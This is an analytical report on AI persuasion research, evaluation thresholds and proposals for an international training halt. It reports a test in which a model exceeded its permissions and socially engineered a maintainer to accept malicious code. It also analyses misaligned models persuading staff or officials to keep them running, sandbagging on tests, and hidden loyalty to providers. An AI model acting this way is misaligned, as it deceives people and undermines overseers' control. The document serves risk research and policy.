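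A few campaigns did use chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the laboratory experiments. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, between 170 and 340 of every 100,000 targeted voters would have stayed that long. An hour is several times longer than a typical laboratory conversation, so the chatbots could hold some people's interest, but few of the targeted voters replied at all.

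None of these figures comes from a randomised comparison of votes. Even the 2025 election experiments did not measure voting, as Science Media Centre Spain noted in its expert commentary. Their participants had also volunteered to talk to a chatbot.

### Exposure, resistance and rivals

The average effect on a target population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those people. If a chatbot moves everyone who replies by 10 points, and 1.7% of voters reply, the average effect across all the targeted voters is 0.17 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that only to 0.34 points, while an equally persuasive one that got every voter to reply would raise it to 10. At such low reply rates, a campaign has much more to gain from getting more people to reply than from improving its arguments.

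Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treated receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Simon cites their estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. For $1 million, a campaign could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, or 10,000 without it. The saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the low cost of AI conversation alone might suggest, because campaigns still have to pay for voters' attention.

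Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to a long conversation and the AI can send them detailed paragraphs. A canvasser on a doorstep has to interest people quickly. Tadepalli also thinks that people who join these studies probably don't hold their views very strongly. This argument is weaker, because paid participants may join for the money and have little say over which issue they discuss. Hackenburg and colleagues also changed the minds of nearly half of the people who initially opposed a policy, though opposition to an unfamiliar policy may be weaker than loyalty to a party.

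Simon believes that getting someone's attention is hard and changing an established view is harder, and he expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. The smaller effect on American voters in the election experiments partly supports him.

Linch, writing for Forethought, places today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, even though AI has beaten experts in the laboratory. Much of this apparent conflict comes from different definitions of persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and persuading large audiences, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion within a conversation that had already started. AI can be more persuasive than experts in conversation and still be worse than a good campaign manager at persuasion in Linch's broader sense.

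Linch also gives more weight, with moderate uncertainty, to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments. This is a reasonable correction to studies of paid volunteers, but such an impression relies on visible influence, so it would miss competent covert influence.

Persuasion also fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, so a campaign that persuades people in January may have to find them again in October.

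Outside the laboratory, opponents can reply to an AI's arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case *for* a conspiracy reported greater trust in AI. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the conspiratorial conversations had little effect on what they wrote, while the debunking ones had a large positive effect.

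The researchers were able to make sure their participants saw a correction. In ordinary life, a correction has to compete for attention just as the original claim did, and people who trust one source may never see it. Rivals with equally good AI should still cancel out some of each other's influence. This protection is weakest when only one side has the best model or when the target doesn't know there is an argument to answer.

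### What the weak field evidence may miss

People may not yet be getting the most out of the models. The Zurich researchers had their system write 16 replies and choose the best, which few ordinary campaigns may have tried. Linch notes that their live accounts ranked far higher among human users than GPT-4o had in OpenAI's offline test, and infers that laboratory tests understate what models can do. The inference is shaky because the two tests scored success differently, and the Zurich system used several models, wrote repeated drafts and told lies. The Zurich system still shows how much a determined user can add to a basic chatbot.

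Ethical rules also keep researchers from testing some methods a criminal could use, such as spending months frightening a lonely person or threatening to reveal someone's secrets. Safety training may limit real campaigns too. One leading model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request from Costello and colleagues to promote conspiracies. If propagandists are getting poor results partly because the best models refuse to help them, those results could improve when they obtain a strong model without such safeguards.

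Poor detection could also explain some of the missing evidence. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on ChangeMyView raised concerns during the four-month experiment that their comments might be AI-generated. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught on its own service, and those may be the careless ones. Tadepalli doubts that anonymous accounts change many minds, because their posts are so easy to dismiss, but he can judge only from the posts he recognises.

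This argument has limits, because investigators would notice ten million people changing their votes even if they couldn't identify the persuader. Undetected AI persuasion could plausibly account for a small swing, a local campaign or a private fraud. But it is a poor explanation for why public opinion hasn't changed dramatically, particularly when campaigns that paid for AI advertisements have acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective.

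### Long relationships with chatbots

A person who talks to the same chatbot every evening already gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The eight-week experiment covers part of this situation, and its result is reassuring about occasional hidden arguments on a single policy. But it did not test what happens when someone comes to depend on a chatbot for comfort, confides in it and asks its advice on important decisions.

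Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes AI Security Institute research that treats relationship-seeking as a separate ability from persuasion and deception. In the institute's long-term studies, people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to AI that was moderately relationship-seeking. Gausen warns that developers who train models to satisfy users' short-term preferences might unintentionally encourage relationship-seeking.

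People can grow attached to a chatbot without adopting its political views. Familiarity can also make a persuader less effective, as it did for Claude in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. But the quiz takers could sometimes tell that Claude was wrong, whereas someone who asks a chatbot they trust whether to leave a job or cut off a relative may never find out that the advice was bad.

A few minutes of debate between strangers is a poor test of this. A proper test would follow people for many months, compare them with others who used a less intimate chatbot, and measure important choices as well as opinions. Researchers would also have to avoid harming the participants who became most attached.

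### One official or one employee

Reach matters much less to someone who needs only one person's help. A foreign government might want a minister to block a treaty, and a thief might want an employee to reveal a password. A misaligned model inside a laboratory would reach its target even more easily, because staff already talk to it as part of their work.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model attempting something like this without instructions. In a test in the summer of 2026, the model went beyond what it was permitted to do in order to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. This attempt required neither a mass audience nor general political skill. The institute cautions that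 a single example of this kind can't show how often models behave this way or how well it works.

A contributor to the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI might also influence a decision-maker indirectly, by approaching the person's allies and constituents and shaping what the person reads. A minister who would ignore a chatbot might listen to three trusted advisers who seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently. The model would need wide access and the ability to plan over the long term, and no experiment supports this conjecture.

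The chance of finding one willing person can be high even when most people refuse. Suppose a model approaches 200 employees separately and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Now suppose the model approaches them one at a time, and each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, which ends the attempt. The model's chance of success falls to about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%. These numbers are invented, and real employees would differ in how easy they are to persuade and how likely they are to report an approach. A model that could identify the most receptive person would do better than this calculation suggests, while requiring two people to approve any sensitive action would make its task much harder.

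## Can a persuasion threshold be defined and tested?

To act on this evidence, a developer or regulator would have to define what result counts as too persuasive and have a test that can show whether a particular model reaches it. The thresholds proposed so far differ greatly on both points.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Is there a test? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats expert humans on average | A larger average effect than the experts' | Yes, a randomised experiment | Crossed, in text conversations between strangers |
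| OpenAI's former High level | The effect of a "country-wide change agent" | No | Nobody has made the comparison |
| OpenAI's former Critical level | Almost anyone acts against their own interest | No ethical one | Far from crossed in the experiments |
| Google's exploratory level | Large, repeated changes in belief and behaviour that lead to severe harm | For the changes, but not for the harm | Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below it |
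| Shanghai yellow line | More than 60% of conversations move opinion the intended way | Yes | One of nine models crossed it with human subjects in 2025, and all ten newer models did with a simulated one in 2026 |
| Shanghai red line | Severe or autonomous mass manipulation | No | None |

### Beating human experts on average

The first threshold is the easiest to state, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that AI crosses it in typed conversations about British policy. AI also crosses a stricter version, which requires that no human in the sample do better. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's individual effect in their first two experiments, the best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average.

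A model could cross this line by a hundredth of a point, so a practical rule would probably set a minimum lead. Suppose the trigger is a lead of at least 5 points over human persuaders. The table applies three tests to the 2026 results: whether the best estimate is at least 5 points, whether the whole 95% confidence interval is above 5, and whether any part of the interval reaches 5.

| AI's opponents | AI's lead in points (95% interval) | Best estimate at least 5? | Whole interval above 5? | 5 still possible? |
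|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elite debaters, against AI in all three experiments | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | No | No | Yes |
| Elite debaters, against AI in their own experiment | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coached debaters | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | No | No | Yes |
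| Coached debaters, against AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) | No | No | No |

On the best estimate, AI easily passes the threshold against ordinary people, narrowly fails against elite debaters and ties with coached debaters when its replies are short and slow. The result for the debaters depends on which AI conversations the researchers compare them with, even though the debaters' 1,030 conversations are the same in both rows. It depends just as much on the burden of proof. A regulator who wanted to be confident that the lead exceeded 5 points would act only on the first row, while one who acted whenever a 5-point lead was possible would act on every row except the last.

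The rule would also have to set any limits on the length and speed of the model's replies. For a trigger aimed at misuse, the right model to test is one without such limits, although testing with them would be more relevant to a service that sends brief text messages.

The choice of topics and participants could change the result too. AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies, which the debaters had selected because they expected to argue them well. The lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial support for the policy was fairly low and 3.7 among those whose support was fairly high, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. A developer that could choose the opponents, topics and participants after seeing some results could probably get the verdict it preferred, so the rule would need to fix all of these in advance.

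These figures also combine results from several AI models. A trigger applies to one model at a time, so each new model would need to be tested in enough conversations of its own.

### The price of a precise verdict

The elite debaters' 1,030 conversations gave a margin of error of 1.5 points either way. Suppose a regulator wants a margin of 0.5. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so making it three times smaller takes nine times as many:

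1,030 × (1.5 / 0.5)² = 9,270 conversations.

The 56 debaters held about 18 conversations each. At that workload, 9,270 conversations would require about 500 elite debaters.

This calculation assumes that the AI side of the experiment also grows ninefold, that answers vary as much as before, and that the new debaters are as skilled as the old ones. If only the debaters' side grew, the margin would fall to roughly 0.7, because the AI's average would still be uncertain. Finding 500 debaters that skilled might be impossible, since all of the original 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

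The regulator could instead ask the same 56 people to hold about 166 conversations each, which would take each person about 39 hours at 14 minutes a conversation. This would be almost as precise as recruiting new debaters, since debaters seem to differ little in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue, but they had asked for far fewer conversations. Recruiting listeners might be harder, because the researchers had already used as many as their budget, timetable and online recruitment pool allowed.

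Even then, if the estimate stayed at 4.6, the new interval would run from 4.1 to 5.1, which would not rule out a 5-point lead. Ruling it out would take a margin below 0.4, which would require more than 14 times the original number of conversations. More data also would not settle which AI conversations to compare the debaters with, a choice that moves the estimate by 1.4 points.

Testing a threshold requires a much smaller sample when the model is far from it. For example, existing data show that AI outperforms ordinary people at persuasion by more than 5 points, and no reasonable increase in sample size would change that conclusion.

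### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A test for OpenAI's former High level for persuasion would have to compare the model with "country-wide change agents". The 2026 experiments included world-champion debaters but no national leaders.

OpenAI could instead have defined the level by its result, such as moving national opinion by a certain number of points. But whether a model reached that level would depend on when people talked to it, because the effect fades. Based on the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, if every adult in a country talked to the AI the day before a referendum, average support might be about 13 points higher on polling day, but only about 2 points higher if they talked to it five to ten months earlier. Both figures assume that everyone would respond as paid volunteers did. Before release, a developer can measure the effect of a conversation but can only guess how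 many people will have one and when.

The statistics are easy for the Critical level. Suppose "almost anyone" means at least 95% of people. If the true share were only 95%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen people would all give in would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If all 59 did give in, that could therefore be good evidence that the model had reached the level. But the trial would have to persuade people to act against their own interest, so no ethics committee should allow it.

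The 2026 experiments suggest that AI was far from this level, at least in a single conversation, since it failed to win over more than half of a policy's initial opponents.

### Google's exploratory level

Google has not put a number on its manipulation level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety rules, gave Google 10% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. Google has a test for part of the level. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its manipulation tests of its models on human studies like the one by Akbulut and colleagues.

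The results of such studies hold only for the topics and countries tested. Akbulut and colleagues needed nine experiments to cover three topics in three countries. If Google added mental health, companionship and romance, and tested all six topics in ten countries, it would need 60 experiments.

The comparison group is another difficulty. Google's level refers to the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, which would still have skilled con artists as well as leaflets. Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with information cards, a much weaker baseline than a professional con artist. A model that outperforms the cards may add little to what criminals can already do, except to make it cheaper.

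Google would then have to convert the experimental result into an estimate of severe harm. For a fraud, it would need to multiply the number of people reached by the share who give in because of the AI and by the average loss. An experiment helps estimate the share who give in. But if a criminal might reach anywhere from 10,000 to 10 million people, the harm estimate varies a thousandfold even if Google measures the model's persuasiveness precisely. For Google's level, a better forecast of how criminals would use the model may be more useful than a larger persuasion experiment.

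### The Shanghai score

The Shanghai yellow line is the most exact threshold tested so far. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which 8,913 people rated statements from 1 to 10, discussed them with a model, and rated them again. The model tried to move each person away from their initial opinion. The lab counted a shift of even one point in the intended direction as a success. A model's safety score is 1 minus its success rate, so a score of 0.4 means a 60% success rate.

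Of the nine models with reported human results, only Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded the threshold, at 63.1%. The laboratory's statement that most models were in the yellow zone is true only for conversations in which another AI model played the person being persuaded. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing whether the subjects were humans or AI models.

The formula also leaves out the control group that other experiments use to separate persuasion from ordinary changes in people's answers. Someone who starts at 1 can only move up, which is the direction the model argues for. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even if no one has persuaded them. Some of the successes probably come from this tendency.

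The score does not account for attempts that backfire. Claude 4 Sonnet moved 63% of people in the intended direction and about 15% in the opposite one, a net success rate of 48%. Qwen-2.5-72b moved 41% as intended and about 28% the other way, a net rate of 13%. Subtracting the backfires would widen the gap between the two models from 22 to about 35 percentage points.

Shanghai AI Lab says it based the 60% line on its own results, and it did not use an estimate of harm. This is reasonable for an early warning, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 60%. The lab recommends assessing the red line through long-term trials, trials with many AI agents and real-world deployments. A real-world deployment could expose the public to the manipulation that the red line is supposed to prevent.

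The persuasion thresholds that are easiest to test are generally the least informative about catastrophic risk. Researchers can measure whether a model beats a debater by a few points, but a model that does so may do no harm. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their interests would be extremely dangerous, but that ability is nearly impossible to test directly.

### People the average leaves out

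A model might have a modest effect on average but a devastating one on a few people. Suppose one adult in 1,000 would hand over their savings to it, or 50,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. A trial with 1,000 participants would have a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it included one who moved the full 100 points on the opinion scale, that person would raise the average by 0.1 points, far less than the usual margin of error.

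Showing that such people are rare takes very large samples. If a trial finds no cases among *n* people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one person in 10,000 is this susceptible, researchers would therefore need about 30,000 participants without a single case. The sample would also have to include people who are lonely, ill or in crisis. They may be less likely to volunteer, and ethics committees have good reason to protect them.

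Hackenburg and colleagues compared groups by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and AI's lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points wherever it was statistically significant. These results are useful evidence about broad sections of the public, but susceptibility to manipulation may not follow any of those categories.

Researchers could report how many people in the treatment and control groups moved by more than, say, 50 points. This would show whether a few people account for much of the average change. It would still miss very rare cases, and an extreme change in a survey answer isn't the same as a ruinous decision.

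### Harm that researchers may not cause

Akbulut and colleagues kept their stakes small because they thought it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Even so, they showed participants a video and a written explanation afterwards and had them pass a comprehension quiz. A debriefing could not undo the harm if a researcher had persuaded someone to empty a real bank account.

Testing may also create risks for other people. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest, partly because they contained personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. Outside scientists can check the statistics from the published data but cannot read most of the conversations to see how the AI persuaded people. A government that wanted to challenge a developer's finding that a model was safe would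 probably need secure access to such transcripts.

### Stand-ins for people

Simulated subjects avoid most of these ethical problems, and they are fast and cheap, but the Shanghai results show how misleading they can be. GPT-4o succeeded with 43.5% of people and 89.5% of simulated subjects, while o4-mini succeeded with 54.3% and 54.7%. o4-mini was the better persuader with people but looked far worse than GPT-4o in simulation, so multiplying every simulated result by the same correction factor would not fix the problem.

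The overall trends were similar enough for Shanghai AI Lab to hope that simulated subjects could become useful once researchers corrected for the differences. The lab's tables moderately support this. The rank correlation between the two sets of success rates is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both sets put the nine models in the same order and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

The result also depends on the choice of simulated subject. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, trained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion. The average shift in its opinions fell from 3.56 points to 1.34 with the same models trying to persuade it. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by testing it on a subject that is harder to persuade.

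Liu and colleagues also tested ten newer models on a simulated voter, but not on people. Success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. All ten models were far above the 60% line, so the test is little help in identifying which ones deserve the most concern. Because the voter was simulated, the test also can't show how many models would have crossed the line with human subjects.

### Trials that finish too late

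Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The Google model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by October 2026 Google was publishing safety results for Gemini 4 Argon. Linch argues that academic research lags so far behind that it is hard to know how persuasive AI was even three months ago. Linch also argues that people understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability to hack or do mathematics.

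Some of the delay comes from using human persuaders. The researchers spent three weeks on the tournament that selected the best amateur persuaders, and the debaters had 21 days' notice to prepare. Human persuaders and participants also had to be online together for live matching, so the researchers collected data in daily four-hour windows.

Measuring how long persuasion lasts takes even more time. A developer that wanted to know before releasing a model how much of its persuasive effect remains after ten months would have to wait ten months, or assume that the effect will fade as it did with earlier models.

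### Models that underperform

A model might also do worse in a test than it would in use. Shanghai AI Lab measured how well models did on a general-knowledge exam, then told them to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at deliberately underperforming. This shows that models can hide an ability when told to, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

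A model could easily hide how persuasive it is by leaving out its best argument, which might just look like politeness. Deliberate failure would be easier to suspect on an exam with right answers, because a clever model would have to miss simple questions.

Safety training can lower a model's score without any intent to mislead. GPT-5.2 had the lowest success rate in the Shanghai voting test, 65.3%, and nearly the lowest in the attitude-change test. It may be a weaker persuader, or its training may limit how hard it pushes people on political subjects. Testers need to know which explanation is right to apply a threshold based on capability, because a malicious user may find a way around such a limit.

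Testers can train a copy of the model to be as persuasive as possible, but this may also change what it argues for. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), Chang, Ho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,014 honest arguments about harmless topics. With no instruction to persuade anyone, the trained model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23% before training. It also argued for plainly harmful acts in 4% of cases, up from zero. A developer should therefore keep such a copy away from users and from staff not involved in the test.

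### The best available remedies

A standard baseline would remove some of the arbitrariness. Developers could agree to use the same topics, control conversation, reply limits and statistical rule, and to include the same older model in every trial. That model's weights should be publicly downloadable so that no company could quietly update or withdraw it. A new model's lead over it would then be roughly comparable across trials. Akbulut and colleagues have already published their test materials, which is a start. But public opinion on the chosen topics will change, and people will become more used to talking to AI. Even a fair comparison between models won't show how much persuasion is dangerous.

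A standing panel of participants could make human trials much faster. Based on the precision of the 2026 experiments, about 1,800 conversations with a new model and 1,800 with the reference model would give a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. With no human persuaders to schedule, a large panel might finish in days. Researchers could also contact the same people months later to see whether the effects had lasted. But panel members would gain experience with persuasive chatbots, which might make them harder or easier to persuade than other people. Regularly adding new members would reduce that problem, but not the more basic one that people who join a panel may differ from those who would never join.

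Proxy tasks could bring tests closer to the harms that matter. For example, researchers could give each participant an invented password and £5 to keep if they don't reveal it, then count how many reveal it to the model. Participants would risk only the £5. A company could run a similar test on its own staff, using dummy access codes and harmless requests to break a security rule. This would test the people a misaligned model would be most likely to approach. The results would still be hard to interpret, since people probably guard a real password more carefully than an invented one, and staff who have agreed to a test may be more alert than usual.

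A quicker kind of proxy measures whether a model tries to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 statements to a simulated person, and used another model to judge whether each reply tried to persuade. A run takes about ten minutes through a company's online service. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. The test revealed this gap in the model's safety training without exposing any member of the public to the arguments.

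The test is quick enough to repeat whenever a new model appears. A later round, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. The judging model agreed with human judges 84% of the time on whether a reply was an attempt to persuade, but it could not reliably grade how strong the attempt was, with accuracy close to chance on a 100-level scale. The test can therefore help check a model's safeguards, but it can't show whether the model is above or below a given level of persuasive ability.

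## Would a persuasion threshold justify an international training halt?

Governments that agreed to halt training would need a shared reason for stopping. Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have drafted several sets of rules for advanced AI. Some list persuasion as a danger or propose banning certain uses of it, but those that would stop training altogether focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task.

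### Where persuasion appears in the proposals

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a March 2024 meeting of leading Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes five red lines that no AI system should cross. Four concern self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious cyberattacks. The fifth, on deception, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four. Mass persuasion isn't on the list. A model that changed ten million votes for a paying client would cross none of these lines, although one that did so to gain influence for itself might count as seeking power.

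The line on deception could still stop a training run. The scientists wanted governments to register large runs, and countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules strict enough. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later session, added that developers must show their own governments that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross such lines. A developer that couldn't show this would presumably have to stop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* warns that the tools for detecting deception are not keeping pace with the models, so meeting that standard would be difficult.

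In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) made persuasion a trigger in its own right. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. A model would meet his persuasion threshold if it dramatically increased the number of people a professional could persuade per dollar. Simon cites an estimate that AI makes campaigning 1.3 to 2.1 times as cost-effective, which is a useful gain but hardly a dramatic one.

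A model that reached Karnofsky's level would get a closer review. If the review found extreme persuasive ability, the model's developer might have to restrict it and protect it against theft by states, and delay development if those protections weren't ready. But Karnofsky thought the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, since a ban would leave the advantage to people willing to break it.

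The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It named large-scale manipulation as one of the risks, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers endorse no specific line, but their list of possible ones, updated in 2026, includes "large-scale superhuman persuasion". This line would prohibit deploying a system that demonstrably exceeds human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations. For self-replication, the list would prohibit development as well as deployment. Since AI has already beaten experts in text conversations, whether the persuasion ban applied would depend mostly on how people use a system.

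In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed similar ideas in London, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). One proposal with notable support was to ban the deployment of systems whose "superhuman persuasion" comes from behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. Limiting the ban to those methods looks like a mistake, because a highly persuasive system might not need personal information, which added very little in the 2025 experiments. Participants also discussed triggers that could justify stopping development entirely, but only in relation to loss of control. They saw persuasion as relevant there, warning that a model without access to money or computers might talk people into getting them for it.

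ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In its brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the group proposes prohibiting AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, improves other AI or lacks a safety case. The list does not include persuasion, though a model that persuaded a guard to release it would break the rule on escape.

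The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a much more detailed proposal for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The researchers mention propaganda as one of several uses of AI that could concentrate power, but their main concern is a misaligned superintelligence. The limit applies regardless of how persuasive the resulting model might be.

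Other recent calls to slow down give similar reasons. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. In July 2026 the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* called for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists problems that include loss of control, concentrated power and too little time for governments to act.

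### A model that persuades the people who could stop it

The best argument for a persuasion trigger is that every safeguard depends on people. Someone has to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or shut it down, and a sufficiently persuasive model might convince that person that it is safe or that stopping would be a disaster. All the safeguards could then fail for the same reason. If so, it would be reckless to wait until a model has this ability before deciding how to respond, and halting training beforehand may be the only reliable option.

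AI might not need extreme persuasive ability to justify a halt. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems would give vast leverage to any power-seeker who controlled them. Its author later became more doubtful that AI would soon be superhuman at persuasion, because persuading others has long helped humans survive and reproduce, so evolution has probably made us good at it. The 2026 experiments largely remove that doubt for typed conversation, but not for a politician's personal relationships.

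How much protection institutions offer depends on how persuasive the model is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of persuading any one official to keep it running. If one official decides, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it must persuade a majority of five officials who judge independently, its chance falls to about 0.9%. But if all five rely on briefings that the same model wrote, they may make the same mistake, and the chance could rise back towards 10%. Keeping some decision-makers and their advisers away from the model would therefore help a lot, and it would cost far less than a halt.

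The committee would offer less protection than a single official against a model that could persuade 95% of officials, because the model would win a majority more than 99% of the time. A halt is much easier to justify at that level, which resembles OpenAI's old Critical threshold. However, nobody can test for it directly, and no published experiment comes close to it.

Governments would need a trigger well below that level to be sure of stopping in time. AI has already passed the level that researchers can test most easily, which is beating experts on average. A treaty based on that easier test would require an immediate halt, even though the models that pass it fail to win over most of a policy's opponents in one conversation. Negotiators would have to choose a level in between, and no one yet knows which test results would show that a model was close to being able to sway almost any official.

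### Theft, internal use and lasting damage

Limits on deployment don't restrict someone who steals a model. If a company can't protect a model's weights from a determined government, not training the model may be the only way to keep that government from getting it. This argument is as strong for persuasion as for hacking, as long as the next model would be much more dangerous than those already available.

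The evidence suggests that a halt would make a modest difference to AI's persuasive ability. If the trend from the 2025 experiments held, ten times the computing power in initial training would raise AI's effect from about 13 points to 14 or 15. This extrapolation is crude and would fail if some new ability appeared suddenly. A halt would also leave today's models in place, and anyone who stole one would already have a better persuader than a professional canvasser, at least by text.

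A company could also cause harm with a model it never released, by using it to lobby legislators, win over regulators or influence its own staff. For the participants in London, one distinguishing feature of unacceptable manipulation was hidden loyalty, where an AI secretly serves its provider instead of its users. Rules on release don't cover some of these harms. Google's manipulation safeguards, for example, don't apply to internal use.

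A government could extend the rules to internal use without stopping training. It could forbid companies from using unreleased models to influence officials, and require them to record who uses a model and for what. Enforcement would depend heavily on employees reporting violations, since an inspector who reads a persuasive letter can't tell which model helped to write it. A halt would be easier to enforce because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than the use of a model.

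The damage might also be hard to repair. If persuasive AI made people worse at telling good sources from bad ones, voters and politicians would be less able to recognise or solve the problem. Some participants in London pointed out that psychological harm can take a long time to appear and differs from person to person. They feared that companies' demands for "quantifiable evidence" could prevent any action.

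They are right that waiting for proof can be a mistake, but the available evidence suggests the effects are partly reversible. Corrections have undone conspiracy beliefs that AI encouraged, and most of AI's effect on policy opinions fades within months. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, another forum post, expresses doubt that a malicious user or a misaligned AI could easily and reliably cause harm this way. The post still calls for more research on people who come to depend on AI companions, where lasting damage seems most plausible.

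A training halt would do little for those people. Hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and they could keep doing so during a halt. If the danger comes from years of using chatbots, regulators should study and restrict the chatbots themselves.

### Arguments for leaving training alone

Persuading millions of people requires an audience, and deployment limits can restrict access to that audience without halting training. A developer can bar political campaigns from its service, cap the number of messages or close a propagandist's account. For elections, this objection to a halt is largely convincing, because campaigns struggle to get voters to reply. The limits would have to bind the developer as well, since a company with a popular chatbot already has the audience that campaigns lack. They would not protect a single official targeted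 for persuasion, or protect the public from someone using a stolen model.

Halting general training also cannot stop the growth of persuasive ability without stopping the growth of other abilities. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast episode with MIRI's Malo Bourgon, presents persuasion as one part of intelligence alongside planning, strategy and invention. Stopping a training run because of one of these abilities means giving up improvements in the others, including those that would help medicine and science.

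Karnofsky's principle is that a safety measure should prevent more expected damage than it costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's halt would sacrifice $200 billion in benefits and the feared manipulation would do $1 trillion of damage. The halt would have to lower the probability of that damage by 20 percentage points to break even. If restricting political uses cost $5 billion, it would need to lower the probability by only half a point. Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to supporting a 20-point reduction.

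Scher and colleagues can justify a halt more easily because they are trying to prevent human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of it unacceptable. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a strong reason to stop training regardless of the persuasion test results, but without it, a halt needs a separate argument that persuasion could do damage on a comparable scale.

A halt based on the size of training runs would also miss post-training and prompting, two of the easiest ways to make a model more persuasive. Post-training can take very little computing power. As a rough rule, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) and each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. Suppose someone trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 56,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each:

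6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (56,000 × 2,000) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

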